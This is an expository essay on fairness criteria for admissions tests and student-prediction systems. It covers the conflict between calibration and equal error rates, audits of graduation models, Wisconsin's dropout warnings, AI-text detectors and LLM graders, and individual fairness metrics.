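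Cole deals with the missing numbers by assuming that the relation between scores and results is known from past experience and that both follow normal distributions. Those assumptions are fine for a worked example, but a real university would have to extend the pattern it sees among admitted students to people it has never taught. The example of the interviewed applicants in the last section showed how wrong the resulting predictions can be.

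Linn's criterion has a strange consequence in Case B, however. With a single cutoff of 0.71, 74% of admitted minority students and 76% of admitted majority students pass. An auditor might conclude that the university had been slightly too generous to the minority. To equalise the pass rates, the university would have to raise the minority cutoff to 0.88 and lower the majority cutoff to 0.70. It would then reject some minority applicants with higher scores than majority applicants it admits.

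The single cutoff favored neither group, since applicants with the same score had the same chance of passing and got the same decision. The pass rates differ because the minority's scores are lower overall, so a larger share of its admitted students are just above the cutoff and a smaller share are far enough above it to be nearly certain to pass. Pass rates depend on both how high the cutoff was and how far above it students scored, so a small difference in the pass rates of admitted students is poor evidence about whether the university held one group to a tougher standard, even though it is the easiest comparison to make.

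Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick (1976) considered criteria that cover refusals as well as selections. One of them adds a second condition to Cole's:

Pr(selected | would pass) and Pr(selected | would fail) are each the same in every group.

This criterion is now called equalized odds. It protects applicants who would succeed, as Cole's rule does, and also prevents a university from admitting weak applicants from one group more readily than from another. Cole's cutoffs happen to nearly meet it in Case B, where about 9% of the applicants who would fail get a place in each group. In general, one cutoff per group may not equalise both rates, because moving it changes both together. Petersen and Novick also described an extension of Linn's rule that requires refused applicants to have the same failure rate in each group too.

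### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The criteria sometimes agree. In Case A, where the groups would pass equally often, the regression rule and the rules of Einhorn and Bass, Thorndike, and Cole all select 20% of each group. All four require separate cutoffs, −0.16 for the minority and 0.84 for the majority, because the same score means different things in the two groups. Accepting Cleary's definition of bias therefore doesn't commit someone to a single cutoff. The criteria disagree in Case B because the base rates differ and the test is imperfect.

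A smaller example shows why those two facts make calibration and equal error rates incompatible. Suppose 100 minority and 100 majority applicants take a test with two possible scores, high and low. In both groups, 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers would pass, so the test is calibrated. Overall, 32 minority and 50 majority applicants would pass.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
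| High score, would pass | 16 | 40 |
| High score, would fail | 4 | 10 |
| Low score, would pass | 16 | 10 |
| Low score, would fail | 64 | 40 |

The base rates and calibration together determine how many people in each group score high. The majority must have 50 high scorers, because 80% of 50 plus 20% of the other 50 is 50 passes. The minority must have 20, because 80% of 20 plus 20% of the other 80 is 32 passes.

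The error rates then have to differ. If the university admits the high scorers, it admits 16 of the 32 minority applicants who would pass (50%) and 40 of the 50 majority applicants who would pass (80%). It also admits 4 of the 68 minority applicants who would fail (6%) and 10 of the 50 majority applicants who would fail (20%). Minority applicants who would pass can complain that they are rejected far more often than their majority counterparts, and the test's maker can truthfully reply that high scorers in both groups have the same 80% chance of passing.

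Now suppose the maker redesigns the test so that the minority has the same error rates as the majority. Of the minority applicants, 80% of the 32 who would pass (about 26) and 20% of the 68 who would fail (about 14) get high scores. Only about 65% of the minority's high scorers would then pass, compared with 80% of the majority's, so the test is no longer calibrated.

The general proof takes one equation. In any group, the odds that a high scorer would pass are

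overall odds of passing × (share of those who would pass who score high ÷ share of those who would fail who score high).

For the majority, this is 1 × (80% ÷ 20%), or 4 to 1, which is the 80% we started with. If two groups have the same error rates, the part in brackets is the same for both. Their high scorers can then have equal odds of passing only if the groups' overall odds of passing, and therefore their base rates, are equal. The exception is a test with no errors, on which everyone who would pass scores high and everyone who would fail scores low.

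The result applies both to scores and to yes-or-no decisions, but a university can have one kind of fairness in its scores and another in its decisions. In Case B the score is calibrated, and Cole's cutoffs nearly equalise both error rates. But an admitted student's chance of passing then differs by group, at 61% for minority students and 78% for majority students.

Darlington had found the conflict by 1971, using correlations. Write a for the correlation between group and results, and r for the correlation between scores and results. The rules then require different correlations between group and scores:

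- a ÷ r under Cleary's definition
- a under Thorndike's
- a × r under a definition close to equalized odds
- 0 under the definition close to demographic parity

If a is 0.2 and r is 0.5, these come to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The Cleary and Thorndike requirements are the same only if the test is perfect (r = 1) or the groups don't differ in results (a = 0).

Darlington's formulas also show that the definitions differ most when a test predicts results poorly. The worse the test, the more strongly Cleary's definition allows its scores to be related to group, whereas the definition close to equalized odds requires a weaker relationship. Thorndike's definition lies between them, but Darlington did not count this in its favour, warning that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". The definitions differ less when the test is good. With an r of 0.9, the first three figures become 0.22, 0.20 and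 0.18.

Computer scientists reached similar results decades later. Hutchinson and Mitchell cite Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), Chouldechova (2017), Darlington and others for the finding that demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible except under special conditions. So when base rates differ, an auditor will find unequal error rates in any calibrated but imperfect test. Whether they are unjust depends partly on whether the base rates are accurate and why they differ.

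### Why the search for one criterion stopped

Petersen and Novick's 1976 article was the most damaging criticism of the group criteria. They pointed out that Thorndike, Cole and Linn had all defined fairness in terms of selection and success, but could equally well have used refusal and failure. Rules restated this way generally lead to different cutoffs, even though one would expect a rule that is fair to people who would succeed to remain fair when restated for people who would fail.

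Case B is an extreme example of how the phrasing of Thorndike's rule can change its result. If the university must award places in proportion to successes, the minority gets 13. If it must instead refuse applicants in proportion to failures, the minority gets fewer than zero. About 269 of the 500 applicants would fail, 69 from the minority and 200 from the majority, and the university must refuse 400. The minority's share of the refusals is therefore 69 ÷ 269 × 400, or about 103, which is more than the number of minority applicants.

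Petersen and Novick concluded that these models "should not enjoy institutional endorsement", but they overstated part of their case. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Petersen and Novick wrongly believed Cole's rule and its restatement could both hold only if base rates were equal. Case B is within a fraction of a percentage point of being a counterexample. A supporter of Cole could also reject the restatement, because someone who thinks it much worse to turn away an able student than to admit a weak one has no reason to treat the two errors symmetrically. But that is a value judgement, and the formulas were supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

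Petersen and Novick proposed stating those judgements directly. The university assigns a value to each outcome, such as admitting a student who passes or refusing one who would have passed, and chooses the cutoffs with the highest expected value. It can give extra value to outcomes that reduce disadvantage. Suppose the university in Case B values only passes, and each majority pass is worth 1. It would choose a single cutoff if a minority pass were also worth 1, Thorndike's cutoffs if it were worth about 1.3, Cole's at about 1.4 and equal selection rates at about 1.5. An admissions committee could at least debate those values. Camilli considers the approach clearly desirable but hard to use, because people may not agree on the values.

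Linn, too, wrote in 1976 that the values implicit in the models needed explicit treatment. That same year, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt connected the competing definitions to ethical theories. Once the dispute was openly about values, many researchers moved on to differential item functioning, which let test makers remove a bad question without deciding what society owed people.

Cleary's approach remained the usual way to check an admissions test. The explanation Dorans and Cook include is that it gives consistent answers for success and failure, uses the whole range of scores instead of a single cutoff, and is easy to calculate. But leaving out high-school grades, or using a less reliable test, can make the regression lines differ between groups even when they would match with better data. If the lines really do differ, using a separate one for each group treats applicants differently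 by group, which some people will also consider unfair. Liu and Dorans would rather look for additional predictors that bring the lines together, though they admit this isn't easy.

Meanwhile, the public argument was broader. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests in 1969, and the civil rights organisation NAACP demanded one in 1974 for tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias. They objected to the tests' effects on black children, and a choice between Thorndike's ratio and Cole's would not have addressed that objection. In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky looked back and judged that the search had failed. They added that the profession's views of fairness were often at odds with the public's, and that the profession had generally failed to act strongly when people misused test scores.

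The testing profession's standards, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, have since moved some way towards the public's view. According to the Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing*, the 2014 edition defines fairness more broadly than the customary statistical questions do and gives test developers more responsibility for achieving it.

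## What group audits of student predictions have found

Cole's cases came with known averages and pass rates for each group. An auditor of a real system has to estimate these from past students' records, and often the group people worry about most has the fewest records.

### How to run an audit

Suppose a college uses a model to flag first-year students who seem likely to fail. An auditor first chooses which groups to compare, ideally before seeing any results, because anyone who compares enough groups will find some gaps by chance. The auditor should then apply the cutoff the college actually uses. For each group, the auditor calculates the share of all students the model flagged, the share of students who passed but were flagged, and the share of students who failed but were not flagged.

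Say the model wrongly flagged 40 of the 400 majority students who passed (10%) and 4 of the 20 minority students who passed (20%). The minority rate is twice as high, but the gap would vanish if the model had flagged just two fewer minority students. To see how much chance could have contributed, the auditor calculates the gap's standard error:

√[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of students behind them. Here that is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 20), or about 9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the 10-point gap, from −8 to 28 points. The model might be flagging minority students far too often, or less often than majority students, and these records can't settle which.

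Records of more majority students would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from having only 20 minority students. With 400 minority students and the same two rates, the interval would run from 5 to 15 points, which would be good evidence of a real gap.

The auditor should then repeat the count for combined groups, such as black women. Suppose 100 students in each of four groups passed, and the model wrongly flagged 20 black men, 10 black women, 10 white men and 20 white women. The rate is 15% for black students, white students, men and women, so separate audits by race and by sex would show no difference. Yet black men and white women were twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as black women and white men. Each split leaves fewer students in a group, so a college may have to pool several years of records to have enough.

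### Predicting who will finish college

In *Inside the Black Box* (2024), Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues audited models like those colleges use to predict which students will graduate. Their data came from a nationally representative survey of US students who were in tenth grade in 2002. The models used 27 facts about each student, such as grades, family background and type of school, to predict whether students who went to a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high school graduation. The sample had 15,244 students, and the models were right about 77% of the time.

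The table shows the results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

| Group | Graduated | Predicted to graduate | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |

The model exaggerated the differences between groups. White students' graduation rate was 16 percentage points higher than black students', but the model predicted a gap of 24 points. This is probably a side effect of converting each student's chance of graduating into a yes-or-no prediction. A student with a 60% chance and one with a 95% chance both count as predicted graduates, so if most students in a group have good chances, the model predicts that nearly everyone in it will graduate.

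Who is harmed depends on what a college does with the predictions. If it uses them for admissions, it will turn away about a fifth of the black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated, while admitting most of the white and Asian applicants who would not. If it uses them to offer tutoring, it will, because of the same errors, offer it to black and Hispanic students who would have graduated anyway and miss 65% of the white students who need it. Gándara and colleagues make a similar point, but warn that staff could still come to see minority students as likely to fail.

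The audit doesn't show how much of the gap in errors comes from a fault in the models. Some of the gap would arise from the difference in base rates even if the scores were calibrated, and none of the audit's four criteria tests calibration. The gaps would matter to the students concerned, but a better model might not remove them.

Gándara and colleagues tried four techniques for narrowing the gaps. Giving extra weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups did very little, which suggests that a shortage of such students in the data wasn't the main problem. Altering the other data to reveal less about a student's race worked better, especially for black students. The most effective technique built a fairness requirement into the training itself. It narrowed the gaps on all four criteria with little loss of accuracy, but no technique closed them. Another technique raised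 accuracy by 10 to 17 points. Such a large gain is surprising for a method that constrains a model, and someone should reproduce it before colleges rely on it.

These techniques also required the researchers to sort everyone into a privileged and an unprivileged group. Comparing only those two groups hid differences within them. For example, the models' predictions were more skewed against black students than against Hispanic students, and the figures for smaller groups varied more depending on which students were used for training.

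The researchers used group criteria mainly because they wanted to study systemic disadvantage, which affects whole groups, and because most techniques for reducing bias are designed around such criteria. They also argue that individual fairness may not be enough when the records themselves reflect injustice. That is a good reason to use group criteria, but not to use them alone. Their audit showed that the model misjudged about a fifth of black graduates, but not which ones, or whether it made the same mistake about white students with similar records. Hu and Rangwala had earlier used individual fairness in a model that predicts who will fail a course.

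### How the verdict changes with the measure and the pass mark

In *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*, Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) applied seven group fairness measures to six models on five educational datasets. The largest dataset covers 20,798 students at 163 US law schools, and the models use it to predict who will pass the bar exam. The table gives the gaps between white and non-white students for three of the models, in percentage points.

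| Model | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 52.5 | 46.7 | 1.3 |
| Support vector machine | 0.5 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| AdaFair | 0 | 0 | 18.9 |

Naive Bayes is by far the worst of the three on the first two measures but easily the best on the third, which is based only on predicted passes.

Le Quy and colleagues rank AdaFair, a method designed to produce fair predictions, first for fairness on this dataset, but its accuracy figures show that it predicted every student would pass. Predicting a pass for everyone guarantees equal selection rates and equal error rates, but it makes the predictions useless. The remaining gap of 18.9 points is the difference between the two groups' actual pass rates. An auditor should therefore check whether a model distinguishes between students at all before praising it for treating groups equally.

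The smallest dataset covers 131 students at three colleges in India. The reported accuracies imply that the researchers tested the models on 40 students, of whom only four, two men and two women, belonged to the lower-performing class. With only two students of each sex, the gap between men and women in how often a model wrongly put them in the higher class could only be 0, 50 or 100 percentage points. Naive Bayes misclassified one of the four, which produced a gap of 50 points, while AdaFair had a gap of 0 because it misclassified all four.

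Measured fairness can also depend on the pass mark. Using data on 649 students at two Portuguese schools, Le Quy and colleagues raised the pass mark in steps from 4 to 16 out of 20. As it rose, a decision-tree model tended to look fairer between the sexes by equalized odds, but less fair by demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity. Sample size may explain part of this. Few students fail when the pass mark is low and few pass when it is high, so the error rate for the rarer outcome is based on a handful of students.

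### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In a survey, 52% of US public schools reported having an early-warning system by the 2014–15 school year. Wisconsin's, the Dropout Early Warning System, ran from 2012 to 2023 and used more than 40 facts about each student, including race and family income. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that schools received a list of students twice a year, with a coloured label showing each student's risk of not graduating on time: green for low, yellow for moderate and red for high.

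The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported that false alarms affected black and Hispanic students more than white students. It concluded that the predictions didn't work and might be worsening teachers' views of students of colour. *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), the outlet's follow-up with students' reactions, repeats this finding.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 students in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* and reached a more favourable view of the predictions. The labels did sort students by risk, since 97% of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labelled high risk. But anyone who took a high-risk label to mean that a student wouldn't graduate on time would have been wrong more than two-thirds of the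 time.

The two accounts also seem to conflict on race. Perdomo and colleagues found that the system underestimated all students' chances of graduating on time, and white students' chances the most. Among students whose actual chance was 80%, the system predicted about 35% for white students and about 60% for non-white students. A school that first helped the students with the lowest predicted chances would therefore have put white students ahead of non-white students who were equally at risk.

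An invented example shows how both accounts can be right. Suppose the system gives red labels to 50 of 1,000 white students and 300 of 1,000 black students, and that 40 of those 50 white students and 200 of those 300 black students graduate. The label is wrong for 80% of the white students who get it and 67% of the black students. Suppose also that 940 of all 1,000 white students and 750 of all 1,000 black students graduate, close to Wisconsin's actual rates in 2019–20. Then 4% of white graduates had a red label, compared with 27% of black graduates. If a red label leads teachers to expect less, it harms far more black graduates. If it brings help, white students have an advantage in the scores over black students with the same real risk.

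The labels may have had little effect. They depended on whether a student's score fell above or below a cutoff, so Perdomo and colleagues could compare students just on either side of it, who were nearly identical apart from the label. Being labeled high risk rather than moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6, so the data are consistent with no benefit or a large one. The study covered 215,000 students, but this comparison used only the 1,888 closest to the cutoff, and it can't show what the label did for students at much higher risk.

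An earlier randomised trial of early-warning systems, in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, found a small fall in chronic absence after a year but no effect on the other outcomes it measured, such as suspensions and low grades.

Wisconsin recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically collected data on the help students received. Without such data, an auditor can't tell whether a red label helped or harmed the student.

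Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the state did not need individual scores. Facts about a student's school and district predicted dropout almost as well as the full model, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They argue that directing help to schools and districts with many dropouts would raise graduation rates at least as much as targeting individual students, and would be cheaper and easier to explain. One student who had attended schools on the north side of Milwaukee likewise told The Markup that the state should use its predictions to improve conditions in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children. However, a struggling student at a successful school might then get no help, which would be hard to justify to that student.

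### AI-text detectors and accusations of cheating

Students flagged by an AI-text detector come under suspicion rather than getting help, so audits of these detectors focus on false positives. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), the best-known audit, tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the eighth-graders' essays. The seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays.

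The researchers suspected that the detectors were reacting to predictable wording, which is common both in AI-written text and in the writing of people with a limited vocabulary. To test this, they had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays and simplify that of the American essays. The detectors then flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays and more of the American ones. This supports their explanation, although the two groups of writers also differed in age and assigned tasks.

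Those detectors are now out of date. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran a newer commercial detector on the same essays. It wrongly flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is a big improvement, but the gap is still serious and too large to be explained by the small samples. The detector's results barely correlated with how predictable the wording was, so the original explanation may no longer apply.

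The same researchers found no consistent bias against non-native writers of Czech. Grammatical mistakes are easy to make in Czech and make a text less predictable, which may offset the effect of a limited vocabulary. For advanced writers, they had only 29 essays per group, and one essay accounted for the commercial detector's entire gap between native and non-native writers.

The strongest recent evidence in the detectors' favour comes from real applications. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the detector GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence, and the researchers found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or those who had taken an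 English test. But these applicants probably wrote better English than many students, and the researchers counted only GPTZero's high-confidence flags.

By 2025, GPTZero was flagging at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. If false positives are still as rare as in the earlier essays, most of this gap reflects a real difference in how many applicants used AI. Even a gap this large is therefore weak evidence of false accusations unless the auditor also knows which essays were written with AI.

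One detector's results also do little to predict another's. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. One flagged every manuscript and another flagged almost none. When a native speaker edited the manuscripts, one detector's false positive rate fell from 17% to 8%, while another's rose from 25% to 32%. The authors and content were the same, so these changes came from style alone. The study had no comparison group of native writers, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

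AI editing is also making it harder to say who has been falsely accused. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of them. After an AI model had polished the prose, under instructions that allowed more rewriting than a simple grammar check, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. A student who wrote an essay and used AI to improve the English could therefore face the same accusation as one who had AI write the whole thing. Whether that is a false positive depends on the college's rules. Students writing in a second language are among the most likely to want such help.

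A detector that produces no false positives on 306 texts could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a university that screened 50,000 honest essays a year would wrongly flag 500 of them. The students would find it hard to defend themselves because a detector, unlike plagiarism software, can't identify a copied source. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) makes this point, and cites anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI. It also cites the detection company Turnitin, which says its tool flags non-native writers significantly more often only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

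Removing AI detectors wouldn't end false suspicion. The programme that Isley and colleagues studied didn't use one, but its admissions officers still suspected that some essays were AI-written. In an experiment, GPTZero classed as human about a third of the essays that officers thought were probably AI-written. The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had written them. An honest applicant whose writing sounds like AI can therefore be at a disadvantage without learning why.

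Anderson (2026), in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, describes teaching low-income, first-generation college applicants who want to study AI's prose style so they can avoid it. The Common Application treats AI-generated content as fraud, but colleges don't usually disclose how they detect it.

### Language models that grade

Audits of AI grading face the problem that Gayed had with the TOEFL essays, where groups may differ in the quality of their writing as well as in how the model treats them. Auditors can avoid this problem by changing only the signs of a student's group in an essay. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) did this by swapping words such as "he" and "she" in student essays, and found small-to-medium changes in the language models' feedback. Differences in ability can't explain those changes, because each essay was compared with an altered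 version of itself. But this method tests only words that an auditor can swap without changing the quality of the essay, and much of the difference between groups of writers is in their style.

A college would also need to repeat such tests whenever it changes models. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which language models selected students, and the size and even the direction of the bias differed between versions. Bias can also vary when the same kind of model is trained on different essays. In the French exam study, *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, only one of ten models trained on different parts of the data showed the small bias by task.

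## Deciding which students count as alike, and testing for it

If an auditor replaces "he" with "she" in an essay, everyone agrees that the two versions are equally good. Most pairs of students are harder to compare. One applicant may have better grades, while another did nearly as well at a much worse school. To test individual fairness then, somebody has to decide how alike the two students are and how differently a university may treat them.

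### A limit on differences in treatment

The standard definition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which they formally published in 2012. They start with a similarity metric, d, which gives a distance between any two students, and require that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of students x and y.

M(x) is student x's chance of each outcome under a decision rule, and D is the difference between two students' chances. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to offer a place, D can be the difference between their chances of a place. Two students at a distance of 0 must then have the same chance, while the chances of two students at a distance of 0.1 may differ by up to 10 percentage points.

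The university in Case B has a single cutoff of 0.71. Suppose two applicants scored 0.70 and 0.72, and the university measures the distance between applicants by the difference in their scores, up to 1. These two are 0.02 apart, so their chances of admission may differ by at most 2 percentage points. The cutoff makes them differ by 100 points, because only the applicant who scored 0.72 gets in, and does so with certainty.

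A lottery can fix this. Suppose an applicant's chance of a place is zero for scores up to 0.24, then rises steadily to 100% at a score of 1.24. The two applicants then have chances of 46% and 48%, a difference just within the limit. No other pair breaks the limit, because the chance never rises faster than the score. Under Cole's assumptions, this lottery fills the 100 places on average, and about one fewer admitted student would pass than under the cutoff.

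Applicants may still dislike it because the definition covers only their chances, so two people who both scored 0.70 can get opposite results. Dwork and colleagues also point out that giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, so Kizilcec and Lee's college with the random number generator would pass. Dwork and colleagues expect the institution to choose, from the rules that meet the condition, the one that best serves its own aims.

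A university that wants to keep its cutoff could ask for a looser rule. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) uses a version of the definition in which the difference in treatment may exceed the distance by a small constant. But applicants on either side of a cutoff can have almost identical scores, so the constant would have to be close to 100 percentage points, which would permit almost any difference in treatment. Some people see this as a problem with the principle rather than with cutoffs. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a rule of this kind would forbid a minimum driving age. Cutoffs are also predictable and cheap to administer, and anyone can check whether an official applied one correctly.

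At very selective colleges, the difference in chances is a lenient measure. If one applicant has a 1% chance and a similar applicant has a 3% chance, they differ by only 2 percentage points, although the second is three times as likely to get in. Dwork and colleagues offer an alternative based on the logarithm of the ratio between the two chances. In this example it is about 1.1, compared with 0.02 for the simple difference.

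The definition does catch abuses that equal selection rates allow. Suppose the university in Case B chose the best 80 majority applicants and then drew 20 minority applicants at random. It would admit 20% of each group. But a minority applicant with a score of 1.5 would have a 20% chance of a place, while a majority applicant with the same score would be certain of one. This would violate the definition under any metric that counts applicants with equal scores as alike.

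### Where a similarity metric comes from

Most universities already have a metric of sorts. An admission score that combines test results and school grades treats applicants with the same total as alike. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019) describes such scores as the usual basis for admission, with a patchwork of affirmative action programmes added. Dwork and colleagues want institutions to publish their metrics so that people can argue about them. They imagine that a regulator might impose a metric or a civil rights organisation might propose one.

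A published metric could include an allowance for disadvantage. Dwork and colleagues note that some admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups. One rationale they describe is that, if unequal access to resources has left some students' potential undeveloped, the strongest students in a disadvantaged group should count as similar to the strongest students elsewhere, even though their scores are lower. This adjustment changes the distances between students in different groups but not between students in the same group.

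In Case B, adding a point to every minority score and then using a single cutoff gives equal selection rates. Smaller additions give Cole's and Thorndike's cutoffs, much as Darlington's allowance did. Apart from the sharp cutoff, each of these rules treats like applicants alike under some metric. A majority applicant who misses out can still object to the adjustment, but the principle that similar students deserve similar treatment won't settle who is right. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the metric places two groups close together overall, individual fairness alone gives them nearly equal rates.

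Ignoring group membership can also produce a bad metric. In one of their examples, the most talented students in one culture go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while in another culture the reverse is true. A selector who doesn't know this and treats all finance students as alike will choose the wrong students from the first culture.

The university could instead ask experienced admissions officers how similar pairs of applicants are, in the hope that they can recognise similar cases even if they can't state a rule for it. With 500 applicants there are 124,750 pairs. At a minute per pair, one officer would need about 2,080 hours, or roughly a working year. Researchers therefore ask about some of the pairs and estimate the rest. Fleisher describes a method by Ilvento that builds a metric from human judgements of similarity, and another by Mukherjee and colleagues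 that can also learn from hand-picked groups of similar cases. However, *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* notes that no method based on a sample of pairs can guarantee fairness for every pair.

A university could also try to learn the metric from its records. For example, it could count two applicants as alike if they have nearly the same predicted chance of passing, which is close to Guion's definition from 1966. Any bias in the marks would then distort the metric. Dwork and colleagues think that machine learning can help most with measuring distances between students in the same group, and that comparisons across groups may need human insight. One of their suggestions is to build a metric for the majority first, and then have people who know the minority students' circumstances match each minority student with a comparable majority student.

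### Tests that avoid an agreed metric

Because metrics are hard to agree on, researchers often use a simpler test. Joseph and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a less qualified person should never have a better chance than a more qualified one. The university then only has to rank applicants, not measure how far apart they are. In Case B, a single cutoff passes this test if the score counts as the qualification, since it never favors an applicant with 0.70 over one with 0.72. Cole's cutoffs fail because they admit a minority applicant with a score of 0 and refuse a majority applicant with 0.80. One weakness, as Fleisher says, is that past oppression affects who has had the chance to become qualified. The rule also allows giving everything to an applicant with 0.72 and nothing to one with 0.70.

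A consistency score measures how closely predictions agree among similar students. In its usual form, it is

1 − average over all students of |ŷ − average ŷ of the student's k nearest neighbours|,

where ŷ is 1 if the model flags the student and 0 if it doesn't, and the k nearest neighbours are the k most similar students in the data. If the model flags a student but only two of the student's five nearest neighbours, that student adds |1 − 0.4|, or 0.6, to the total before averaging. A score of 1 means that every student got the same prediction as all their neighbours.

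This still requires a measure of similarity, but researchers usually choose a ready-made one. Hu and Rangwala (2020), in *Towards Fair Educational Data Mining*, compared students' grades in earlier courses. For each course, they divided the difference in grades by the range of grades and subtracted the result from 1, then averaged over the courses. With grades from 0 to 4, a student with a 3.0 and a 2.0 has a similarity of 0.94 to one with a 3.5 and a 2.0. Giving every course equal weight is a judgement about which students are alike, even though it looks like a default setting. A first programming course counts no more than a calculus course, even when the model predicts who will struggle in advanced programming.

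Another approach is to change a student's group label and check that the prediction stays nearly the same. This test needs no similarity metric, but a model that never uses the label will pass automatically, even if it relies on other information that reveals the student's group. Fleisher adds that the test rules out affirmative action, since any deliberate allowance for a group changes the prediction when the label changes.

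Counterfactual fairness is a more demanding version, introduced by Kusner and colleagues in 2017. It requires that, for a student with record x in group a,

Pr(prediction is y, had the student been in group a | x, a) = Pr(prediction is y, had the student been in group a′ | x, a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. To work out the right-hand side, an analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about which facts affect which others. The analyst changes the student's group in the model, follows the effects through to grades and other facts, and only then makes the prediction.

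The two tests can give opposite results for the same rule. Suppose belonging to the minority in Case B lowers an applicant's score by exactly one point because of worse schools. A minority applicant who scored −0.1 would then have scored 0.9 in the majority. If an auditor changes only the group label, the score stays at −0.1 and the applicant is rejected both times, so the single cutoff passes the test. If the auditor also changes the score to what it would have been in the majority, the applicant is admitted, so the cutoff fails. Adding a point to minority scores fixes this failure, as it did when the university adjusted its metric. People who disagreed about the adjusted metric would probably disagree about the causal model too.

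### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher begins with a case in which individual fairness works well. Two applicants from the same high school have similar grades and SAT scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The metric ignores wealth, so it places them only 0.01 apart, and their chances of admission should differ by no more than that. A model trained on past admissions gives the wealthier applicant a chance of 0.9 and the other a chance of 0.7, a difference of 0.2. Fleisher agrees that something is wrong here, but disputes that fairness means treating similar people similarly.

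A system that recommends rejecting every applicant treats similar applicants alike, because it treats everyone alike, yet applicants who could have succeeded have good reason to call it unfair. One could reply that the system is unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher finds this unconvincing, since nobody would correct a rejected applicant who called it unfair. Even if the reply were right, individual fairness would still permit decisions that are plainly wrong.

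I think the example is correct but less damaging than it looks. Rejecting everyone also gives every group the same selection rate and the same error rates, so most group criteria allow it too. In practice a university has places to fill, so it can't reject everyone, but it could still impose some arbitrary penalties on everyone equally. For instance, a warning system could raise every student's estimated risk by the same amount and still treat similar students alike.

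A more practical worry is that the judges may share a bias. Suppose 100 admissions officers estimate how far apart two applicants are on a 100-point scale, each with an independent random error of about 5 points. Their average will typically be off by half a point. But if they all also underrate one applicant's school by 3 points, the average will be off by about 3 points however many officers the university asks. Researchers who learn metrics from people often rely on averaging to remove mistakes, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the judges share. The learned metric could make the bias harder to notice, because decisions that follow it will look consistent.

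Fleisher proposes using individual fairness together with group criteria, which can reveal biases visible only in aggregate. In this example, comparing admission rates might show that the university admits an unusually low share of applicants from the underrated school. That would give the university a reason to investigate, though it wouldn't show whether the judges or real differences were responsible.

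Fleisher's third objection is that a university must settle much of the moral question before it can build a metric. He compares two universities that both use race in judging applicants. The first trains a model on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The model is accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The second adds points to black applicants' SAT scores to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to test preparation, so it might count a black applicant with 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can write down a metric under which it treats similar applicants similarly. Most people will see a moral difference between the two universities, but that judgment rests on their own views about race and opportunity, which the definition doesn't supply.

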